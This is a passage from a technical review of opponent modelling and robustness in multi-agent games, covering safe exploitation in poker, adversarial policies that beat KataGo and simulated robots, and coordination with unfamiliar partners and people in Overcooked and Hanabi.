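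Li and Huang also tested feigned weakness, using an opponent that first showed a strong bias and then switched to the best counter-strategy. Their agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand with the budget and 1.25 without it. The check does not depend on the model, so a mistaken model can reduce the agent's gains but cannot raise its expected loss above the budget. However, the budget applies to each hand separately, whereas safe exploitation limits the total loss. A budget of 0.15 chips a hand permits an expected loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands.

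Scarce data limited the gains. Twelve of the opponents deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations instead of making one or two obvious mistakes. The method responded to only one of these twelve opponents within 800 hands, and to seven within 5,000. In a somewhat larger version of Leduc, three opponents made mistakes that a best response could exploit for at least 1.30 chips a hand, but the situation in which they made them arose so rarely that the method gained nothing in 800 hands.

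Li and Huang repeated the test outside poker, in the bluffing game Liar's Dice. Their method gained 0.181 chips a hand against scripted opponents. It also played 12 opponents produced by a learning algorithm, which were close to equilibrium and left little to gain. It beat 11 of them and earned 0.0065 chips a hand on average across the 12.

The exact check takes only milliseconds in these games, but it has to examine the whole game tree. This is impossible in a game as large as Go, so researchers search for a program's weaknesses instead.

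### Hidden cards

In real poker, an opponent who folds does not show its cards, so an agent that estimates behaviour only from revealed hands will get a biased model, and more data will not remove the bias. In an example from Guo (2026), *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, the opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and either calls a bet and reveals its cards or folds and hides them. Every revealed hand is a call, so the agent would conclude that the opponent never folds.

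The agent can correct this if it knows how often each type of hand occurs. For example, if about 500 of 1,000 hands should be strong and the agent sees 450 calls with strong hands, the opponent must have folded about 50 of the strong ones, or 10%. But this works only if the agent stays in the hand long enough to see the cards, which can be costly.

Guo's method is designed to reveal more cards while keeping the agent's worst-case expected payoff at or above a set floor. The number of hands needed is roughly inversely proportional to how often a safe strategy can reach the situation in question. In a million-hand simulation against an opponent that folded too often in the last betting round, the agent could guarantee a gain of 0.692 with active probing, compared with 0.485 from observing public actions alone. The floor holds against any opponent, but the corrected model assumes that the opponent's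 strategy doesn't change.

### Partners and third players

The worst case is a natural benchmark in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it is less useful when the players share interests. In the earlier example of the park and the station, the subject agent can guarantee 1.2 points a day by going to the park at random 40% of the time, even if the other agent is trying to avoid it. But the other agent usually follows it, so always going to the park would score 2.4 points a day.

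Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, propose a robust response for general-sum games in which the agent separately sets its confidence in its prediction of the opponent's play and the amount it is willing to risk. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, address opponents that try to exploit an agent's willingness to adapt. Their algorithm looks for the best way to play against several classes of opponent, but if it finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome, which removes the opponent's incentive to exploit it.

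With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees the equilibrium payoff. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, it pays each of them a point. If all three toss fair coins, each breaks even on average, and no player can gain by being the only one to change its strategy. But if two of them always show heads, the third loses 1 point a round on average by continuing to toss a coin. It could avoid the loss by showing heads too, but only if it predicted what the others would do.

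Jeary and Turrini suggest extending their method to several players by measuring safety against the worst case of the agent's starting strategy. In this example, the coin toss loses 1 point a round in the worst case, so the guarantee would be of little use. The result by Müller and colleagues also extends to more players, but it guarantees only that the agent will do almost as well as its chosen safe strategy would have done against the same moves by the others. If that strategy is the coin toss and the other two players always show heads, the agent could still lose about a point a round. A second guarantee helps here, because the agent must also do nearly as well in the long run as the best fixed strategy, which is to show heads and lose nothing.

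## Searches for opponents that defeat trained agents

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly, so researchers train a second agent solely to beat the one being tested. They call the second agent's strategy an adversarial policy and the tested agent the victim. Most victims in this work learned by self-play, playing a very large number of games against copies of themselves.

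### Self-play as an opponent model

A self-play agent predicts its opponent with what is in effect a single candidate model, a copy of itself. The Go program KataGo, for example, combines a neural network with a tree search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search follows the suggested moves several steps ahead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that a self-play agent takes its opponent's replies from its own network.

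That candidate is correct during training but wrong against any other opponent. Suppose the network estimates that a player who chooses an odd opening has a 20% chance of winning, when the real chance against this network is 90%. Neither copy chooses the opening, so training never corrects the estimate. Training usually includes some random moves, but if each step of an unusual ten-step plan has a 1% chance of occurring, the whole plan occurs about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The patient agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma also got stuck because it never tested whether defection would give a better result.

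In theory, self-play can remove such errors. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains only against its latest version cycles from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back. If it responds to the average of all its past versions, the overall frequencies of its moves approach one third each, which no opponent can exploit. But this result requires an exact best response at every stage, and no network can compute one in a game as large as Go.

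The analogy with a model space is limited. A network can generalise, so KataGo beats professionals who play differently from it. Its weights also stay fixed during play, so it has no belief to update and can lose repeatedly in the same way. Because both Go players see the whole board, the result of a position under perfect play doesn't depend on who the opponent is, and a program that evaluated every position correctly would need no opponent model. The gap left by self-play is therefore better described as a set of positions that the network has not learned to evaluate, because a copy of itself would not have created them.

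### Simulated robot contests

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that other researchers had trained to control simulated robots in four contests. In "You Shall Not Pass", a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The others were a football penalty and two versions of sumo wrestling, one with humanoid bodies and one with four-legged "ants". The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents.

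Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversary against it. A frozen victim is part of the environment, so training the adversary is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The adversary could not inspect the victim's network and received a reward only at the end of each game. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

In "You Shall Not Pass", the adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues repeated the contest with a "masked" runner, whose input always showed the blocker in a typical starting position.

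| Blocker | Win rate against the normal runner | Win rate against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner, which could not see the adversary, won almost every game. An adversary that was good at blocking would have stopped this runner too, so the unmasked runner must have fallen because it saw the adversary.

The victims could cope with most unfamiliar behaviour but failed against the particular kind that the search had found. Opponents that moved at random or applied no force at all won less than 1% of games in "You Shall Not Pass" and sumo, though they won 30% to 50% as goalkeepers in the penalty contest. When Gleave and colleagues recorded the activity inside the victims' networks, they found that the adversary produced the most unusual activity, but a random opponent's was nearly as unusual.

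The attack did not always work. In humanoid sumo, where the adversary loses at once if it falls over, it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less than normal opponents did. The attack also did poorly when the agents had ant bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes (15 joint positions instead of 24). A four-legged body is probably also harder to topple.

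Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a runner retrained only on the adversary could no longer deal with a normal blocker, and one retrained on both lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then attacked the retrained runners and found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first. These lay flat and tripped the runner, so the retraining may have fixed the original confusion but left a more ordinary weakness.

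### The attacks on KataGo

The robots were less capable than people, so greater skill might have protected them. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. Training it took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

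The adversary's search predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's own network, without access to its weights. The adversary therefore had a nearly correct model of its opponent, while KataGo modelled the adversary as another KataGo.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After only 20 GPU days of training, it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo examined eight positions per move, the adversary's success depended heavily on an accurate opponent model. It won 88% of games if it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but 15% if it assumed that KataGo did not search. Once KataGo had a simple rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

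Wang and colleagues then attacked the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often lowers this estimate only one move before the capture. The table shows the results of this "cyclic" adversary against KataGo without the patch. A visit is one position examined during the search.

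| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary's true win rate at 10 million visits could be anywhere from 58% to 84%, because only fifty games were played, but search clearly wasn't a practical defence.

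The adversary beats KataGo, a program that defeats professional Go players, but loses to human amateurs. It was trained with 14% as much computation as KataGo and learned one trick but little general skill.

People can also learn the adversary's strategy. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Other people have used the attack against the Go programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

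The adversary itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its opponent model was wrong in these games because it was still predicting KataGo's replies. But a player that loses to amateurs should not win any games against programs this strong, so even these few wins suggest that they share a weakness with KataGo.

### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 KataGo network at 4,096 visits.

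In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of this defence and tested two others. The first was iterated training, in which an adversary and a victim took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings.

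| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of iterated training | Cyclic, by the last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of iterated training | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
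| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues put the point at which KataGo becomes superhuman at 64 visits.

In the gift attack, which is not cyclic, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would then need to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Similar shapes occur in ordinary games where the rule makes no difference, which may explain why self-play had not corrected the mistake.

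With iterated training and enough search, each new victim won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, and the final victim could beat all the earlier adversaries. However, small changes in the size of the ring or in the stones inside it were enough to defeat it again, although a person would find these variants about equally easy to defend against. Adding one attack to the training games therefore covered that behaviour and little beyond it, much like adding one candidate model to a list.

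The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of its victim's computation to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but it won only 4% at 4,096 visits. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when the network searched 65,536 positions. Before any of these defences, KataGo had lost most of its games even when it searched 10 million positions.

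The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks cannot be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning gives an agent little reason to explore. But all the programs they attacked had learned by self-play, so the experiments cannot separate its effect from a more general weakness of neural networks. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the victim keep learning during an attack.

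### Results from 2025 and 2026

KataGo has since adopted transformers. The release notes for *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) list experimental support for training them. AI Sensei, a company that analyses Go games, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the resulting network makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This improvement in ordinary play does not show whether the cyclic attack still works. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained played at the level of top humans but still lost to the attack.

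In August 2026 Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost 3–0 to the Go program AlphaGo, said that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing messy, apparently foolish moves. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026), this works even when the program starts with nine extra stones. His description fits the cyclic attack, but it was a live-stream remark, not a test of a particular network. The latest measured result appears to be the 56% against the May 2024 network, so it is unclear how robust the 2026 networks are.

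In a well-publicised match in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 by playing normally with a two-stone head start. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he had five hours of thinking time in the deciding game, against KataGo's 20 seconds per move, and won by avoiding fights and securing territory. He needed the head start, whereas a weaker player who knew the cyclic attack had beaten KataGo after giving it nine stones.

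In other games too, ordinary matches are a poor guide to robustness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic that were about equally strong against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. Only one such opponent was trained per agent, so chance may have affected the size of the gap.

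Cooperative games need a different kind of search, because a partner can always ruin the result by refusing to help. In one test in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an ordinary adversary brought every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins, which reveals nothing about the victim. The paper's method instead searches for "rational" adversaries, whose behaviour would make sense with some partner. In the cooking game Overcooked, this search revealed that one victim relied on the two players always walking around each other clockwise. With a partner that did not, the two got stuck, each waiting for the other to move out of the way.

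### How often ordinary opponents cause such failures

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and its win rate gives a lower limit on the victim's exploitability. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the victim is robust. During iterated training, three of the adversaries did relatively poorly against the victims they had trained to beat, so those victims looked robust. The final adversary then beat all three victims, even when the victims searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

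The win rates also don't measure how often an agent will fail against ordinary opponents. KataGo lost 97.3% of games to an opponent that set out to capture a ring in every game. If one opponent in 10,000 played that way, KataGo would lose about one game in 10,000 to the attack. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did, so such failures were probably rare in normal play.

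KataGo's failure rate depends on what its opponents know. Once the attack was public, players on the internet began finding new cyclic positions, and KataGo's developers added these to its training. Any failure rate estimated from earlier games would have been too low for opponents who had read about the attack.

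## Trials with unfamiliar partners and people

KataGo lost to opponents trained to beat it, but a partner who wants the same result as the agent can also upset its plans by working in a way it did not expect. Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with partners the agent has never met. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) specifies that the agent and its partners have not trained together or agreed on a way to communicate. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) also assumes that the agent cannot control its teammates and that they are trying to cooperate.

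Some errors in an agent's model of another player do more harm when the two are cooperating. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) compare two small games in which the agent expects the other player to make no mistakes. In the competitive game, the agent picks a move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for a shared payoff of 8, but both players get 1 if its partner makes a mistake.

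### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues built a test of cooperation from the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate for 20 points. Three of the five kitchens matter most here. In Coordination Ring, the cooks block each other unless they walk round the counter in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them around it.

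Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games per kitchen, each played by a pair of people, and split the recordings in half. They trained a separate network on each half to imitate the players. One network served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a person during tests. Agents that had trained only with themselves did well with their own copies but much worse with the stand-in. An agent that had trained with the first network did much better with the stand-in.

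A further test gave a planner a model of its partner, the stand-in. The planner did well when the model was exact, but when it had the other imitation instead, the two players got stuck in loops. Both models came from recordings of the same kind of player, so even a modest error was enough to spoil the plan.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained on human play scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. The self-play agents often expected everyone to walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they waited at one pot while the person filled the other.

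The advantage was smaller with real people than with the stand-in, probably because people learned to work around the agents' habits. The advantage itself may have arisen just because the imitation behaved more randomly than a self-play partner and so exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one self-play agent in many different kitchens.

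### Training with varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human recordings with a varied set of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 self-play agents from different random starting points so that they develop different habits. It saves each agent before training, halfway through and at the end, to represent different levels of skill. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all 96 fixed versions.

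The table shows the average number of dishes delivered per game with three kinds of test partner.

| Training partners | Imitation of people | Self-play agents of mixed skill | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained agents with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three skill levels (Fictitious Co-Play) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
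| All three skill levels and varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Most of the gain came from including less skilled partners. The first column is the most informative, because none of these agents had trained on human play. The large gain with untrained agents is less surprising, since a third of the partners in Fictitious Co-Play are untrained. Adding partners helped up to a point. Deliveries with the human imitation rose from 8.4 with four self-play agents to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

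Strouse and colleagues also had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a changing series of partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model that imitated human play. Participants earned 10 cents per dish and an average bonus of $6.74, equivalent to about 3.4 dishes per game across all partners. They also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though only narrowly over the one trained with the human imitation model.

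### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, argue that most failures in the original game come from situations the agent has never seen, rather than from a failure to understand its partner. A new partner may create such a situation by walking a slightly different route or putting a plate on an unusual counter. To test this, they trained ten self-play agents in the usual way and ten more that also trained only with themselves but began their training games from a wide range of situations.

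| Kitchen | Usual training, with own copy | Usual training, with another agent | Varied starts, with own copy | Varied starts, with another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts removed almost all of the gap in Forced Coordination, but only 40% of it in Coordination Ring and 58% in Counter Circuit. The starting situations came from games between the same agents that Gessler and colleagues later tested together, so each agent had practised in situations that its test partners create. The results support their diagnosis, but a designer could not collect such situations in advance for a partner who is truly unknown.

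Their new version of the game hides some information from each cook, so partners have to interpret each other's actions. Varied starts were not enough in this version.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran the test that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They trained self-play agents in kitchens drawn from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts, leaving out the original five. They recruited 80 people, 40 each for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Their agent scored significantly higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play did, even though only Fictitious Co-Play had trained in the test kitchen.

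Jha and colleagues' agent scored lower than E3T, a method that makes the training partner partly random and learns to predict its actions. E3T had also trained in the test kitchen. Participants still rated Jha and colleagues' agent higher than E3T, and it collided with them less often. It tended to step out of the way, which may have lowered its score. In 100 kitchens that none of the agents had seen, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored no points with new partners.

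Training with varied partners can still help when the training environments are also varied. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. With new partners and new goal positions, Jha and colleagues' method scored about half as much as a method that varied both partners and environments. Zhang and colleagues' agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

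Seventy-three people played Overcooked with this agent and five other agents in the two kitchens Jha and colleagues had used. Zhang and colleagues' agent had the highest average score, and participants rated it the most adaptable. The comparison left out E3T, so it does not show which of the two works better with people.

The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and scores tended to be higher in games where it predicted well. This does not prove that prediction raised the scores, because skilled players may be both easier to predict and better at the game. Removing the prediction task during training lowered scores when the agent played with other artificial agents, which is better evidence that prediction helps.

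### Partners and opponents who learn

The simulated human in Carroll and colleagues' study never changed, so an agent trained with it could not learn to exploit people's tendency to adapt. In *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) try to anticipate such changes, mainly in competitive games, by building a series of models of a steadily improving opponent.

1. The agent practises against several opponents. From these games it learns a simulator of the game and a basic model of how opponents act.
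2. In the simulator, it looks for the opponent's best reply to its own current play. It tries each possible action followed by random sequences of later actions, and keeps the action that can lead to the highest reward.
3. It adjusts a copy of the basic model towards these replies. This gives a model of an opponent that is one step ahead, and the agent can repeat the process to get further levels.
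4. It mixes the predictions of all the models, giving more weight to those that fit the opponent's recent actions.

In matching pennies, for example, the basic model might give tails a probability of 30%. The agent wants to match, so it shows heads. The opponent's best reply is tails, so the next model might give tails 90%. If the two models start with equal weight and the opponent then shows tails, Bayes' rule raises the second model's weight to 75%. The mixture now gives tails a probability of 75%, and the agent switches to tails. Yu and colleagues smooth the weights over time, so their agent would change more gradually, and it also keeps updating the basic model with the opponent's real actions.

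The experiments used the Triangle Game, a simple contest between moving particles, and a football game in which the agent is the goalkeeper. Some opponents never changed, "learning" opponents kept training during the match, and "reasoning" opponents also predicted the agent's next action. The table compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with Meta-MAPG, which trains agents to adapt to opponents that learn.

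| Game | Opponent | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Meta-MAPG | Yu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Game, score | Fixed | −13.29 | −2.01 | −1.19 |
| Triangle Game, score | Learning | −18.42 | −5.76 | −1.66 |
| Triangle Game, score | Reasoning | −20.51 | −6.14 | −2.75 |
| Football, win rate | Fixed | 40.6% | 44.4% | 59.5% |
| Football, win rate | Learning | 21.5% | 36.6% | 51.3% |
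| Football, win rate | Reasoning | 25.8% | 31.1% | 64.2% |

Using only the basic model worked about as well against fixed opponents but worse against the other two kinds. The imagined levels therefore seem to help because, as Yu and colleagues say, they let the agent anticipate how an opponent will improve.

However, these opponents improved in much the way the simulator assumes, by trying to maximise their reward against the agent's current play. The paper's argument that the mixture converges to the best weights again requires a grain of truth, meaning that the opponent's true policy is one of the imagined policies. A person who experiments, gets bored or copies the agent might not follow any of these policies. The only cooperative test paired agents that used the same method, so it did not involve an unfamiliar partner.

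### Language models that guess at strategies

A language model's training data covers many games and strategies, so the model may recognise behaviour that a designer did not think to include. How far an agent can use this knowledge depends on how it has the model guess the opponent's strategy. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), the language model picks the opponent's strategy from a fixed menu, and the agent then simulates several plans and plays the best one. The model cannot pick the opponent's true strategy if it is missing from the menu.

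The agent in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) plays rock-paper-scissors, using a language model to write hypotheses about its opponent, such as "opponent counters my previous move". It scores the hypotheses by how well they have predicted recent moves, and can add new ones during the game. These can include a behaviour missing from the earlier hypotheses, but only if the language model proposes it.

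A correct guess about an opponent can change an agent's decision. *SAGE* (2026) gives examples from Goofspiel, a game in which players bid numbered cards to win prizes. In one round the prize was worth 3, and the agent was about 80% sure that its opponent always bids the value of the prize. It therefore bid 4, the lowest card that would beat a bid of 3, and kept its 5 for a later prize. An equilibrium strategy would have bid 1 slightly more often than 4. The agent won in these examples, so they do not show how often such guesses are wrong or how much wrong guesses hurt the agent's results.

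A language model's stated reasons for its moves are weak evidence that it understands its opponent. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) collected explanations for nearly 32,000 moves in repeated games and found that most referred to the opponent's strategy. Two other language models classified a sample of the explanations, and one counted even a simple reaction, such as cooperating because the opponent had cooperated, as opponent modelling.

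The hide-and-seek experiments by Xie and colleagues give a better test, because the opponents were programs whose beliefs and action probabilities were known. GPT-5.4 chose the best response far more often when it was given the opponent's actual beliefs. This reduced its expected loss by about 0.19 points a round, in a game worth one point a round. Correct beliefs also led to better choices than beliefs shuffled between decisions, so their content mattered.

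Asking a model to predict before it acts had mixed results. GPT-5.4 played against an opponent that models how others learn. When it had to write down a prediction first, it gained 9 points per 50-round match as the hider and 1.7 as the seeker, though the seeker's gain could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model, played against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. When asked to predict first, it scored about 27 points lower as the seeker and 32 lower as the hider. Differences between the prompts may explain part of that drop.

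A model can also act consistently on a bad prediction. Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen until the parts of its answer agreed more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were less accurate than always guessing 50%. A player can do well even with poor forecasts. In the earlier game of matching pennies, the less accurate candidate led to the better plan.

### Programs written by language models

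Language models can also write a complete strategy before the game starts. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), a language model had two hours to write and test a program that would cooperate with independently written partners. It could test the program only with partners it made itself. Some of the finished programs check for signs that the partner is following a different convention, and adapt if they find them.

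Chirra and colleagues had language models write programs to play Overcooked, then paired programs from separate runs in six kitchens from Gessler and colleagues' new version of the game. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged between 130 and 218 points, depending on the kitchen. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play had averaged between 1 and 46 when paired with other agents trained by the same method. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together.

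Separate runs of a language model are not entirely independent, because they share training and may produce the same conventions. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that the models had simply memorised solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, but its programs still beat the earlier methods. The models also did well in two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves. A shared background may be an advantage for cooperation rather than a flaw in the test, since people also rely on common habits when they work with strangers.

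### How new were the partners?

Many test partners come from methods close to those used in training, which weakens the test. Strouse and colleagues' self-play test agents varied in random starting point, network design and amount of training, and Fictitious Co-Play varies its training partners in two of these three ways. Jha and colleagues tested agents with others produced by the same method from different starting points, as is common in this field. The I-DID experiments with generated candidates had a similar weakness.

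Hanabi is a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners. Chirra and colleagues tested Hanabi agents with three kinds of partner: agents from other runs of the same method, bots trained on records of human games, and a bot that follows a set of conventions popular with human players.

| Agent | With agents from other runs | With bots trained on human games | With the convention bot |
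|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with added randomness | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, which limits what agents read into past moves | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program, with the conventions supplied | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program, with the conventions supplied | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

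Self-play with added randomness has the best result in the first column and the worst in the other two. Giving Claude the conventions greatly improved its play with the bot that uses them, but made no clear difference with the bots trained on human games. In effect, the conventions added that one bot's true behaviour to what Claude could expect. Chirra and colleagues warn that a varied set of partners held back from training may not resemble the partners an agent will meet. They did not test their agents with live players.

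Greater variety among the training partners also does not guarantee better results with people. Zhang and colleagues found that the training partners used by CoMeDi, a method designed to produce different conventions, disagreed more on average about what to do (0.43) than those used by their own method (0.30), but their own agent scored higher with people. Training in many kitchens probably explains part of its advantage. CoMeDi had done well in an earlier trial with 25 participants and one kitchen, reported in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), where it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score of 3.25 achieved with an expert human partner.

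People are the most convincing test partners, but their ability to adapt makes the results harder to interpret. If a person learns to walk around an agent that doesn't move aside, the team's score rises even though the agent has learned nothing. Short games also give the agent little time to learn about its partner. Jha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used games of 200 steps, while *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used games of 2,400 steps, partly to measure adaptation within a game.

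Most of these trials also assume that the person shares the goal the agent was trained on. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that has both onions and tomatoes, and a person who uses only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soups worthless. Its training partners differed in skill and habits, but they had all learned from the same reward, so none had a reason to avoid onions.
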